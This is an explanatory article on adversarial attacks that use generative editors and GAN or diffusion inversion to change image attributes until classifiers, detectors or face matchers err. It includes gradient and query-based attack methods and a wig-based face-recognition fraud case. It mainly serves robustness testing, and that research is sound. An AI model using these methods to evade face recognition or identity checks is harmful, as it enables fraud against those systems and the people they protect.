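# Adversarial attacks that edit image attributes with generative models

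## What an attribute-editing attack is

An attribute-editing attack uses a generative model (the editor) to change attributes of an existing image (the source image) until a computer-vision model gives a wrong answer. Attributes are properties that people can name, such as hair colour, expression, lighting or weather. The attacked model may be a classifier, which puts one label on an image; a face matcher, which decides whether two photographs show the same person; a detector, which finds objects and draws boxes round them; or a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. People use these attacks to get past deployed systems or to test which ordinary variations in appearance cause a model to fail. Researchers mostly call them semantic attacks and count them among the "unrestricted" adversarial examples.

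### The pixel bound, and why dyed hair falls outside it

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, computes a score for every label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered or built so that f returns a wrong label while people still recognise what it shows. The classic case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They worked out, for every pixel of a photograph, the direction of change that would raise the classifier's error, and moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction:

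x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss that training minimises, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and ε is the step size. They set ε to .007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. The classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Such a small step is enough because its effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output can change by εmn, and for a photograph n easily exceeds a hundred thousand.

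In its most common form, a pixel-norm bound allows no pixel to change by more than ε. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a robin photograph that a classifier recognised with 98.23% confidence, then mislabelled after changes of no more than 4/255 of the range to any pixel. The bound limits what the attacker can do and also keeps the original label correct. If the change is too small to see, the image still shows a robin, so nobody has to check the label.

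Editing a photo to change someone's hair color changes thousands of pixels by a large amount. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) edited several facial attributes and measured pixel changes of up to 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range. Raising the pixel bound ε that far would also allow pictures of something else entirely. The bound therefore can't guarantee that an edited image keeps its true label, and the attacker is limited only by what the editor's controls can express.

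People outside laboratories never kept to the bound, and they can change an attribute without a generative model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts a case in which, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used various wigs to evade a face-recognition service and verify fake driver's licences, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

### The general form, and a pair of glasses

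Write the editor as G. It takes the source image x and a list of numbers a, its controls, and returns the edited image G(x, a). Let o(x) stand for the label that people give an image, and let y = o(x) be their label for the source. The attacker then looks for values of a such that

f(G(x, a)) ≠ y, while o(G(x, a)) = y.

In a targeted attack, the model must also return a particular wrong label chosen in advance. The notation G(x, a) comes from Joshi and colleagues, but their definition required only that f(G(x, a)) differ from f(x), regardless of the label people would give. Suppose f detects smiles and the control adds a smile. The answer changes from "not smiling" to "smiling", which counts as a success under their definition even though the classifier is right. This is a label change, meaning that the edit has changed the correct answer.

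In one of their cases, the attacked model classifies face photographs as female or male. The source is a photograph of a woman, and the editor is a Fader network, an early attribute editor, with a single control for eyeglasses. The attacker runs the photograph through the editor at some starting value of the control and feeds the result to the classifier. A loss function compares the scores for "female" and "male". Backpropagation, which computes how each number in a network affects the final result, then runs back through the classifier and the editor to find which direction of change in the control most favours "male". The attacker moves the control slightly in that direction and repeats the process, leaving the source photograph and the weights of both networks unchanged. The search ends when the classifier outputs "male" for an image that a person would still say shows a woman, now wearing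 glasses.

On 500 test photographs, this search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.0%, from 99.7% on unedited faces (the paper's appendix gives 95.6%). Taking the worst of ten random settings of the same control left accuracy at 89%, so most of the drop came from the search rather than from adding glasses. These figures don't show how many of the errors were genuine. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, lists the paper among those that did not evaluate image quality. The attack success rate is the share of attempted images on which the attacked model gives the answer the attacker wanted. The valid success rate is the share on which the model errs and people still give the original label. The classifier erred on 48% of the images with glasses, so the valid success rate is at most 48%, but nobody measured the actual rate.

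The editor is a second network, and its own faults can cause errors that nobody set out to test. Joshi and colleagues require the editor, G, to reproduce everything in the source that is not being edited and to change each attribute without affecting the others. Real editors do neither perfectly. Any difference between the source and the output when no edit is requested is called reconstruction error. If changing the age also changes the hair, the two attributes are entangled. On faces, such faults can add up to identity drift, where the picture no longer shows the same person and a face matcher is right to reject it.

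### Where the controls lie

An encoder-decoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns the source image into a latent code, a list of numbers representing the image, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. In an attribute editor of this type, the decoder also receives the attribute values, which serve as the controls. The code must not carry the attribute as well, or the decoder could rebuild the image without using the controls. Fader networks address this by training another network to predict the attribute from the code, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make the prediction fail.

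A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which maps a list of random numbers z to an image, and a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Changing the numbers in z changes the image, but the numbers are not labeled, so someone has to find which direction in the space of z opens a mouth or darkens hair. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of attacks on face recognition, describes two earlier attacks that search for harmful directions of this kind. A plain GAN also has no input for a photograph, so to edit a real one, the attacker must first find the z, or latent code, from which the generator reproduces it. This step is called inversion.

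In practice, many attribute editors combine these two designs by training an encoder-decoder with a discriminator. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), a recent face editor, uses a reconstruction loss to preserve content unrelated to the attribute, an adversarial loss to make the image realistic, and a classification loss to make the requested attribute appear. None of these losses measures whether the correct answer for another model's task stays the same after the edit.

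A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. During training, random noise is gradually added to images, and a network learns to estimate that noise. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, removes noise from a latent code, which a decoder then turns into pixels. *DiffAttack* (2026), an attack on face recognition, produces its faces by passing a latent through that decoder with the decoder's weights frozen. An attacker can alter the starting noise, the latent at any intermediate step, or whatever guides the denoising, often a text prompt. This can take a lot of computation, and according to *DiffAttack*, earlier diffusion attacks often needed lengthy optimisation or retraining for each target.

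### What the attacker can see

The search for the glasses depended on white-box access to the classifier's gradients. NIST defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, used to test a model against the worst case. For an attribute edit, the gradients matter most because they show how each control affects the error.

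A black-box attacker sees only the attacked model's outputs, usually a score for each label. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing one of the editor's controls slightly, recording how the scores change, and repeating this for each control. Each change requires one query to the attacked model, so this takes far fewer queries for an editor with ten controls than for a photograph with a hundred thousand pixel values.

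Many deployed systems return only an answer, without scores. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that an attack can succeed using the answer alone. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, which may be random noise, and takes random steps that bring it closer to the source image, keeping a step only if the answer stays wrong. The final changes were roughly as small as those made by the best gradient attacks of the time. The Boundary Attack changes pixels, but the same method can adjust an editor's controls, starting from a drastic edit that fools the model and moving back towards no edit. NIST reports that recent black-box methods, including decision-only ones, typically need under 1,000 queries.

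An attacker who cannot query the target model can build the image against a substitute and hope that it also works on the target. Success against a model that was not used to make the image is called transfer. A result obtained with full access shows how much damage an attack could do in the worst case. To find out what an outsider could do, a tester would have to repeat the search with only the outsider's access.

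### When an edited image counts as adversarial

With the pixel bound gone, the field long made do with informal descriptions of what an unrestricted adversarial example is. Fazlija and colleagues wrote a definition that people can test. It assumes a source image x with exactly one correct label, which the attacked model gets right. Without that assumption an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image untouched, or by pushing the model from one acceptable label to another. The edited image x′ must then satisfy three conditions:

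- **Semantic preservation:** the label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
- **Attack success:** the model's label for x′ differs from that label.
- **Imperceptibility:** the average human rating of how modified x′ looks lies within a tolerance Δ of the average rating for originals.

The ratings run from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2. Raters judge each image without seeing the source, so an edit can pass even if it would be obvious to anyone comparing the two. For example, if an edit turns brown hair black, the rater sees only a person with black hair.

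An edit that turns the hair bright blue can be flawless and leaves the face's label unchanged, since people do dye their hair blue. If the classifier errs, the image satisfies semantic preservation and attack success. But raters judge whether somebody has modified the picture, and blue hair encourages them to say yes. An unedited photograph of a person with blue hair might well score no better. Edited images fail imperceptibility if their average rating is more than 0.2 below that of the originals, which happens if just over a fifth of raters score them one point lower and the rest score both the same.

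Imperceptibility measures whether an image looks suspicious, which matters only for some purposes. An attacker who has to get an image past a human moderator needs it, but a tester checking whether a face matcher copes with dyed hair, or a detector with fog, does not, because a wrong output is still an error if the picture looks retouched. *StyleAT* similarly distinguishes deepfake detection, which flags an image as synthetic or edited, from face recognition, which still has to decide whose face it is. The valid success rate therefore leaves out imperceptibility.

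### Editing an image and generating one from noise

The definition in *SCOOTER* deliberately excludes a related attack that generates images from scratch. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN whose generator takes a class label and random numbers z. They then fixed the class and searched for values of z that produced images the attacked classifier labeled differently. One term in their loss kept z near a random starting point so that the search would not end at the same image every time, and another favored images that a second classifier still put in the intended class. They count any image as a success if people can label it and the model labels it differently, so their definition doesn't require a source image either. Their example is an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign instead of putting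 stickers on an old one.

When an image is generated from scratch, there is no source image to reconstruct and no identity that could change. There is also no known label, only the class requested from the generator, so Song and colleagues had to ask people what each image showed. One of their targets was a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified defence, a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes that covered 94.2% of test images. The guarantee does not apply to images generated from scratch. Of the generated digits that this classifier labelled differently from the requested class, people gave 88.8% the requested label, but the figure was only 57.3% for images meant to show a 1. For the other 42.7% of those images, the classifier's disagreement with the requested label does not establish an error.

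The correct label is easier to establish for an edited image than for one generated from noise, because people have already labelled the source and the attacker changes only part of it. However, the edit must stay faithful to the source. When it does, it links the model's error to one photograph and one named change, whereas a digit generated from noise shows only that the classifier fails somewhere within a class.

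## Deciding which edits leave the correct answer unchanged

Before searching for an edit, a tester has to write down what the correct answer is, who decides it, and which attributes the editor may change. Turning a woman's brown hair blond doesn't change the correct answer for a face matcher, because dyeing her hair wouldn't make her a different person, but it does for a classifier that sorts portraits by hair colour.

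*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) classifies changes to an image x by their effect on its correct label o(x), which is given by an oracle. A change Δx is a nuisance change if o(x + Δx) = o(x), and a semantic change otherwise. (This is nearly the opposite of what "semantic" means in "semantic attack", where the edit is supposed to keep the label.) The definition doesn't refer to the size of the change or the attribute involved, so nobody can sort attributes into safe and unsafe ones before specifying the task.

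Some edited images have no correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives its oracle an extra "garbage class" for images that nobody could label. If an editor smears a face beyond recognition, no answer from a gender classifier would be correct, so a wrong answer isn't evidence of how the classifier handles faces. In the paper's experiments, a group of people stood in for the oracle, and an image had a new label only if at least 70% of them agreed on it. Fazlija and colleagues' definition uses the most common label instead. If 45% of judges call an edited animal a dog, 35% a cat and 20% something else, "dog" is the correct label under that definition but falls short of the 70% threshold.

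Whether an edit changes the correct answer also depends on how the label is worded. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a Google paper on finding which attributes a classifier relies on, calls one of its test models a "perceived gender" classifier. The correct answer for that label is whatever viewers say, so an edit can change it. If the label is instead the gender that the person in the photograph stated, no edit can change it, but a classifier that sees only the edited picture may have no way to get it right.

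### Irrelevant, correlated and defining attributes

An attribute is irrelevant to a label if people would give the same label whatever the attribute's value. It is part of the label's definition if changing it is enough to change the label. Correlated attributes occur more often with one label than with another but do not determine the label. The same attribute can fall into different categories depending on the task. A smile defines the label in a smile detector, is irrelevant to a face matcher, and is correlated with the label in a gender classifier.

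In *SemDiff*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers by changing several attributes at once inside a diffusion model. To get pictures of women classified as male, they let the attack vary smiling, youth, tan, jawline and eyebrows. They describe smiling and youth as neutral, and a strong jawline and bushy eyebrows as corresponding to the male class. But when they varied one attribute at a time, changing the smile fooled the classifier on 90.6% of images, compared with 69.3% for eyebrows and 45.6% for jawline. They suggest this may be because the men in the dataset of celebrity portraits smile less than the women. If so, smiling is not neutral for this classifier. Even so, a woman who stops smiling still looks like a woman to a viewer, so the classifier's new answer is a real error, and it points to a fixable bias in the training data.

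The jawline is different because people also use it to judge gender. As the editor widens a woman's jaw, the classifier's score for "male" rises, and so may the share of viewers who say they see a man. A moustache is stronger evidence, and many viewers would decide on that alone. A tester who allows either edit has to ask people about each image, because the attribute's name doesn't show at what point their answer changes.

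Joshi and colleagues attacked their gender classifier by editing attributes that include all these cases. Glasses are weak evidence of gender. A viewer might use nose shape, eye shape and eyebrows as evidence, and the list also includes a moustache. An attack that edited only nose shape reduced accuracy to 14%, much further than glasses did. The classifier may depend too heavily on noses, or the edited faces may have looked more like the other gender to people as well.

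Edits that each leave the correct answer unchanged may change it when combined. To get dogs classified as cats, Dai and colleagues gave their attack four controls: "happy dog", "dog with fur of cat", "dog with short snout of cat" and "dog with pointed ears of cat". Many dogs have pointed ears, and pugs have short snouts, so neither feature alone turns a dog into a cat. But the last three controls, applied together and strongly enough, remove much of what people use to tell the animals apart. The attack penalises large changes, and in one published example the weights on those three controls are only 0.0054 to 0.0420. These weights are internal settings of the editor, though, and don't measure how cat-like the result looks. A test therefore needs to limit the combination of edits as well as each one.

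Dai and colleagues used a second classifier, rather than people, to keep edited images of dogs recognisable as dogs. Their search rewards images that this classifier still puts in the original class. They hypothesise that its errors are relatively independent of the attacked model's, but this is doubtful when the edited attribute is correlated with the class. If both classifiers learned from portraits in which men rarely smile, both may have learned to treat smiling as a sign that a face is female. The second classifier could then reject a valid image of an unsmiling woman, or accept a face that most people would now call male.

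For attacks on any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Dai and colleagues chose to edit weather and blur. Fog is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a goldfinch until it is thick enough to hide the bird. Their attack on pictures of churches could make the building old or wooden, or set it at night. The building is still a church after any of these edits, but an old wooden church can look a lot like a barn, which is another ImageNet class. So the specification has to give a range of allowed values even for an irrelevant attribute.

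### When the model should have changed its answer

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when an edit changes the correct one. If an editor turns a frown into a broad smile and a smile detector still outputs "not smiling", the detector is wrong, but an attack that counts only changed answers would miss the failure. Jacobsen and colleagues call x* an invariance-based adversarial example when o(x) ≠ o(x*) but the model gives the same answer for x and x*.

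The same misclassified image can show that a model is too sensitive or too invariant, depending on the source image. Suppose people see a dog in an edited image, but the model classifies it as a cat. If the attacker started from a photograph of a dog, the model was too sensitive, because its answer changed when the correct answer did not. If the source was a photograph of a cat, the model was too invariant, because it kept the same answer after the correct one had changed. The specification for an attribute edit must therefore fix the source image's label before anyone can say which failure the test is meant to find.

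Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier they could run backwards. They combined the class scores of one ImageNet picture with the remaining information from a second, then reconstructed an image from the mixture. The image looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

Training a model to ignore certain changes makes it more likely to keep its old answer when one of those changes alters the correct one. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones. For each of 100 handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found the most similar training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations. They then altered the original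 to look more like that image, without changing any pixel by more than 40% of the range from black to white. At least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 altered images, and for 88% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand within the same limit.

They then tested these images on a classifier with a certified defence, which guarantees the original label for 87% of test images under any change within the 0.4 limit. On the 100 automatically made images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the certificate, but it matched people's labels for the changed images only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it matched people's labels 12% of the time, which is about chance for ten digits. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the same answer for every image within the limit, including some that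 showed a different digit.

Any single limit on pixel distance is too loose for some changes or too tight for others. A little ink can turn one digit into another, while a slight rotation alters many pixels and leaves the digit the same. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure without this fault is as hard as building a perfect classifier for the task. A list of permitted attributes has a similar problem, because a rule that specified, for every face, how far the jaw can widen before viewers change their answer would already contain the viewers' judgement.

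Counting every changed answer as an error becomes harmful when a developer uses the results of an attack as training data. The training set will then contain women with added moustaches labelled "female", whatever people see in them. A classifier trained on enough of these images learns to ignore moustaches, and it may then fail on unedited photographs where the moustache was good evidence. Training a classifier to ignore a change only when the task justifies it does less harm. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained their models on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the models agreed with people more often on the altered images, though those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model.

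### The same search, run to explain a classifier

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different in an image for a classifier to give another answer. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines it as the smallest semantically meaningful change that produces a desired output. Someone whose passport photograph a machine has rejected could use one to see what to fix. Finding it takes nearly the same calculation as an attack. Both look for an image x′ that minimises

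L(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x),

where L is small when the classifier f outputs the target label y′, d measures how far x′ is from the source, and λ sets how much that distance counts.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses an ordinary gradient attack for this search. Such an attack, run directly on an undefended classifier, produces noise that a viewer can't interpret. The method therefore passes each candidate image through a diffusion model before it reaches the classifier. The diffusion model adds a little noise and then removes it, which erases fine pixel patterns but keeps visible changes such as a raised corner of the mouth. A second stage restores the parts of the image that changed only slightly. In the paper's example, a search for a smile also alters the hairstyle, which presumably has nothing to do with smiling. An attacker who wants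 to edit only one attribute also has to undo such unintended changes.

People still give the label y to the image in a successful attack, but in many counterfactual explanations the image has visibly changed to class y′, so the classifier's new answer is correct. Researchers can add a term to the search to favour either result. Dai and colleagues used a second classifier to keep the image in its original class. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) used a second model, trained to resist small pixel changes, to steer the image towards a realistic member of the target class.

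Without such a term, the same procedure can produce both edits that change the correct answer and edits that don't. StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style*, trains a generator together with the classifier, then changes the generator's internal controls one at a time to find those that move the classifier's score most. Changing up to ten of them flipped the answer on 93.9% of faces for a perceived-age classifier and on 100% of images for a classifier of retinal disease. These would be similar attack success rates, but the leading attributes for the retina classifier matched known signs of the disease, so its new answers may well have been right. For the age classifier, everyone who described the leading attribute in a user study used the word "glasses", and adding glasses does not change a person's age. *Explaining in Style* warns that the true label of an edited image may not have changed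 and that the classifier's response may reflect bias in its training.

StylEx also found that ear shape was among the attributes that most affected a classifier of cats and dogs. Dai and colleagues used pointed ears to attack such a classifier. The edit is much the same in both papers. We can tell whether it explains a correct decision or reveals a mistake only by asking people which animal they see in the edited image.

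### Two ways to fool a face matcher

A face matcher compares two photographs, so the correct answer depends on both. If an attacker edits a photograph of Anna and the matcher compares it with another photograph of her, the correct answer is "same person", and the attack succeeds when the matcher fails to recognise her. The edit leaves that answer unchanged only if people who compare the two pictures still say that both show Anna. In this case, any change that makes her look less like herself weakens the attacker's claim to have fooled the matcher.

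If the matcher compares the edited photograph of Anna with one of Beth, the correct answer is "different people", and the attack succeeds if the matcher classifies them as the same person. The correct answer stays the same as long as people still see two different women, even if the edit makes Anna look like a stranger. But such an edit weakens the claim that Anna herself could pass as Beth. To support that claim, a tester needs people to confirm both that the edited photograph still shows Anna and that it does not show Beth.

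The attributes an attack may edit also depend on the task. Joshi and colleagues treat hair colour and glasses as variable and the features that carry a person's identity as fixed. They edited nose shape in an attack on a gender classifier, where it is only evidence of gender. For a face matcher, nose shape is part of what identifies the person, so a test of recognition should not change it.

### A specification for one test

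The example below tests whether a face matcher still recognises people after ordinary changes in appearance. Judges compare the edited portrait with a different photograph of the same person, because the source image would have the same background and pose as the edit and make the comparison too easy. People also make mistakes with unfamiliar faces, so half of the pairs are unedited, the same proportion of unedited images that Tramèr and colleagues used. The threshold of seven judges in ten matches their 70% rule. The number of judges and the ranges are illustrative.

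| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Attacked model | A face matcher that compares an edited portrait with a second, unedited photograph of the same person |
| Correct answer | "Same person" |
| Judges | Ten people per pair, who never see the source image. Half of their pairs are unedited, and some pairs show two different people |
| Question to judges | "Do these photographs show the same person?" with the answers yes, no and cannot tell |
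| Label survives if | At least seven of the ten answer yes |
| Permitted attributes and ranges | Hair colour, from black to light blond. Expression, from a neutral closed mouth to an open smile. Glasses, either absent or with clear lenses that leave both eyes visible |
| Combinations | All three may change together, and judges see the combined result |
| Attributes to hold fixed | Shape of the nose, eyes and jaw; apparent age; skin tone |
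| Pairs to exclude before the attack | Pairs that the matcher already rejects, pairs that fewer than seven judges accept unedited, and source images with glasses or covered hair |
| Valid success | The matcher returns "different people" and the label survives |
| Images that judges reject or cannot label | Count as failed attempts and stay in the total |

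## Reconstructing the source image before editing it

An attribute editor generates every pixel of its output, including the parts that the edit should leave alone. It must therefore be able to reconstruct the source image accurately, because any error in the reconstruction will carry over into the edited image. If a face matcher rejects a photo edited to add a smile, the cause may be a reconstruction error rather than the smile.

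Reconstruction errors are common. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) reconstructed a portrait of Barack Obama. The result was easy to recognise but slightly too smooth, with small details missing. Their early experiments, some of them with other GANs, gave faces that no longer looked like the same person. Unusual content is harder to reconstruct. In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) found that existing methods failed to reproduce face paint or a hand. After slight smoothing, "same person" is still the correct answer for a face matcher, but if the likeness is lost, that answer is wrong before the attack has edited anything.

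### Encoder-decoders

An encoder-decoder takes the source image x as its input, so it can reconstruct x in one pass. The tester sets the attribute values c to those the image already has and computes G(x, c). Ideally the output equals x, but in practice it differs because training only makes the two similar on average over many images.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face matchers through StarGAN, an editor of this type, and added a step to reduce the error. They looked for a slightly altered input x′ whose reconstruction comes closest to the real photograph:

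x′ = argmin ‖G(x′, c) − x‖

The encoder then received x′ in place of x. If the editor tends to lighten skin, for example, x′ will have slightly darker skin than x, and the two errors will cancel. But the search for x′ uses the unedited attribute values c, so the errors may not cancel once c changes.

### StyleGAN's latent spaces

Methods that invert StyleGAN, a family of GANs best known for realistic faces, can search for the latent code in several spaces. StyleGAN draws 512 random numbers, z, and a small "mapping network" turns them into another 512 numbers, w. Each generator layer that takes style input receives a copy of w. A generator of 1024 × 1024 images has 18 such layers.

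| Space | What it holds | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The random numbers that enter the mapping network | 512 |
| W | The vector that leaves the mapping network, the same for all layers | 512 |
| W+ | A separate vector for each of the 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S, or style space | The values that each layer computes from its vector, one for each of its channels | One per channel |

The definition of S comes from *StyleFusion* (2021), a paper on editing separate regions of an image. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found S much less entangled than the other spaces, with many channels that each control one visible attribute.

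A 1024 × 1024 colour image has about 3.1 million values, but a code in W has only 512 numbers to describe it. Abdal and colleagues got no reasonable reconstructions in W, but good ones in W+. In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) point out that papers use the name W+ in two ways. Some require each of the 18 vectors to be one that the mapping network could have produced, while others allow any numbers. Allowing any numbers gives a closer fit, but the search can then reach codes that the generator was never trained on.

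### Three ways to invert a GAN

All three methods minimise some version of the same loss:

L(w) = λ₁ ‖x − G(w)‖² + λ₂ P(x, G(w)) + λ₃ (1 − ⟨C(x), C(G(w))⟩)

The first term compares pixels. Abdal and colleagues found that comparing pixels alone doesn't lead to a good reconstruction, so they added the second, perceptual term, P. It compares a network's internal responses to the two images. The network is trained on photographs, and its responses depend more on shapes and textures than on exact pixel values. LPIPS is a common measure of this kind, where 0 means no difference. The third term compares identity. C is a face-recognition network that turns a face into a vector, and the term is small when the vectors for the source and the reconstruction point in the same direction. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

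The identity term can make a test unreliable if the attacked model is a face matcher built on the same network C or a closely related one. The inversion has already tuned the reconstruction to score well on that matcher, so the matcher may accept it even if people see a different person.

The oldest of the three methods optimises the code for one photograph at a time. Abdal and colleagues started from the code of StyleGAN's average face and adjusted it in many small gradient steps to reduce the pixel and perceptual terms. The face has to be in the standard position. When they moved one face 140 pixels to the right, the search could fail to produce a valid face.

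StyleGAN also takes in random noise maps, which add fine detail, and the search can adjust these too. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) reports that this raised the best reconstructions from about 20 to as much as 45 decibels of PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy. Typical pixel errors fall from 10% of the full range to about 0.6%. It is less clear whether this helps an attribute edit, because the edit changes the latent code and leaves any part of the face stored in the noise maps as it was. Roich and colleagues deliberately kept important information out of the noise maps.

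The second method trains an encoder on many photographs to predict the code directly. The encoder takes less than a second per image, while optimisation takes minutes, but Tov and colleagues note that optimisation usually matches the original image more closely.

In the third method, pivotal tuning, Roich and colleagues adjust the generator. They first optimise a code in W, which gives a face similar to the source but not identical. They then hold this code, the "pivot", fixed and train the generator's weights for 350 steps so that the pivot produces the source image. An extra loss term keeps the images from nearby codes close to what the original generator would have made. The tester therefore has a slightly different generator for each source image or small group of images.

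### Exact reproduction or useful controls

A close reconstruction doesn't guarantee that editing controls will work. Abdal and colleagues reproduced photographs of cars with a generator trained only on faces. But when they moved gradually between the code of a car and the code of another kind of image, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They conjecture that the early layers had produced a face and the later layers had painted a car over it. A "smile" control applied to a car's code would have no smile to change.

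Tov and colleagues measured the same problem within a single subject. They trained one encoder that could output any 18 vectors and another, called e4e, that outputs one vector and 17 small offsets from it. The e4e loss penalises large offsets, and a discriminator trained alongside the encoder penalises vectors unlike those the mapping network produces. This keeps the codes near W, the space in which StyleGAN was trained to generate images. The restriction raised the perceptual distance between the source and its reconstruction from 0.17 to 0.23 on faces and from 0.36 to 0.45 on horses. For one photograph of a white horse, the unrestricted encoder kept the saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head, while e4e produced a more realistic horse that was less faithful to the original.

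Tov and colleagues then asked 87 people which result in each pair looked more realistic. For unedited faces, 56% of the answers favoured e4e. After an edit, 86% did, so much of the damage done by the free encoder showed only after editing. However, the question was only about realism. They give the example of reconstructions that add a convincing beard to every man, which would still look realistic to people but no longer match the source.

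Roich and colleagues compared pivotal tuning with e4e and with plain optimisation, using 1,000 celebrity portraits. Identity similarity comes from a face-recognition network.

| Measurement | Pivotal tuning | e4e | Optimised in W | Optimised in W+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual distance, unedited (lower is closer) | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Identity similarity, unedited | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
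| Head rotation produced by the same edit | 14.9° | 14.6° | 15.0° | 11.2° |
| Identity similarity after a 10° rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Time per image | Under 3 minutes | Under 1 second | About 1 minute | 4.5 minutes |

The third row shows the trade-off, with the same change to the code turning the head by 15° in W but only 11° in W+. A method can therefore seem to preserve identity because it changes the image less, so Roich and colleagues also compared the methods at equal rotations. Pivotal tuning still preserved identity best, but its lead over W+ shrank from 0.05 on unedited faces to 0.01 after a 10° turn. It solves most of the reconstruction problem but leaves much of the identity drift caused by the edit.

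Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. Tov and colleagues measured a perceptual distance of 0.23 for e4e, while Roich and colleagues measured 0.40 for it on faces from the same collection. So a tester choosing between editors has to run them all on the same images with the same code.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

To edit a photograph with a diffusion model, the attacker needs noise that the model will turn back into that photograph. Adding random noise isn't enough, because the model may produce a different picture when it removes the noise.

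DDIM is a way of running a diffusion model in which the starting noise fully determines the result. At each step the network ε_θ estimates the noise in the current image. Subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the clean image, x̂₀, and DDIM mixes the guess with slightly less noise than before. DDIM inversion applies the same formula in the other direction, from less noise to more, as in *MDP* (2023), a paper on text-guided editing:

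x_{t+1} = √α_{t+1} · x̂₀(x_t) + √(1 − α_{t+1}) · ε_θ(x_t)

Here α_{t+1} sets how much of the image remains at that noise level. An exact reversal would need the network's estimate at x_{t+1}, which the step has not yet computed. The formula instead uses the estimate at x_t, which is nearly the same if the steps are small. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2023) says that the method becomes accurate only with many steps, such as 1,000.

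The errors build up because each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 50 steps adds an error of 0.1% and also enlarges the error it receives by 5%. The total error is then 0.1% × (1.05⁵⁰ − 1)/0.05, or about 21%, compared with 5% if the steps only added their own errors.

Text guidance makes this worse. To follow a prompt closely, editors usually compute two noise estimates, one with the prompt's embedding C (the numbers that represent its text) and one with the embedding ∅ of an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

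ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(x_t, C) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)]

When the guidance scale s is 1, the noise estimates for the empty prompt cancel. Edits need a larger scale, often 7.5, and sampling at that scale doesn't retrace the path of an inversion made at s = 1.

Null-text inversion, by Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, corrects the path at every step. The procedure, for which *Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) gives pseudocode, is as follows:

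1. Run DDIM inversion at s = 1 and store every intermediate image.
2. Set s to 7.5 and start denoising from the last stored image.
3. At each step, adjust the empty prompt's embedding by gradient descent until the result lands as close as possible to the stored image for that step.
4. Continue from the point actually reached, and keep the adjusted embedding for use in the edit.

Null-text inversion corrects toward the stored path at every step, so a small error at one step doesn't grow over the next fifty. It leaves the model's weights and the prompt unchanged, so the attacker can edit the image afterwards by changing the prompt. But it is slow, taking more than 2.5 minutes to edit an image in Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues' comparison.

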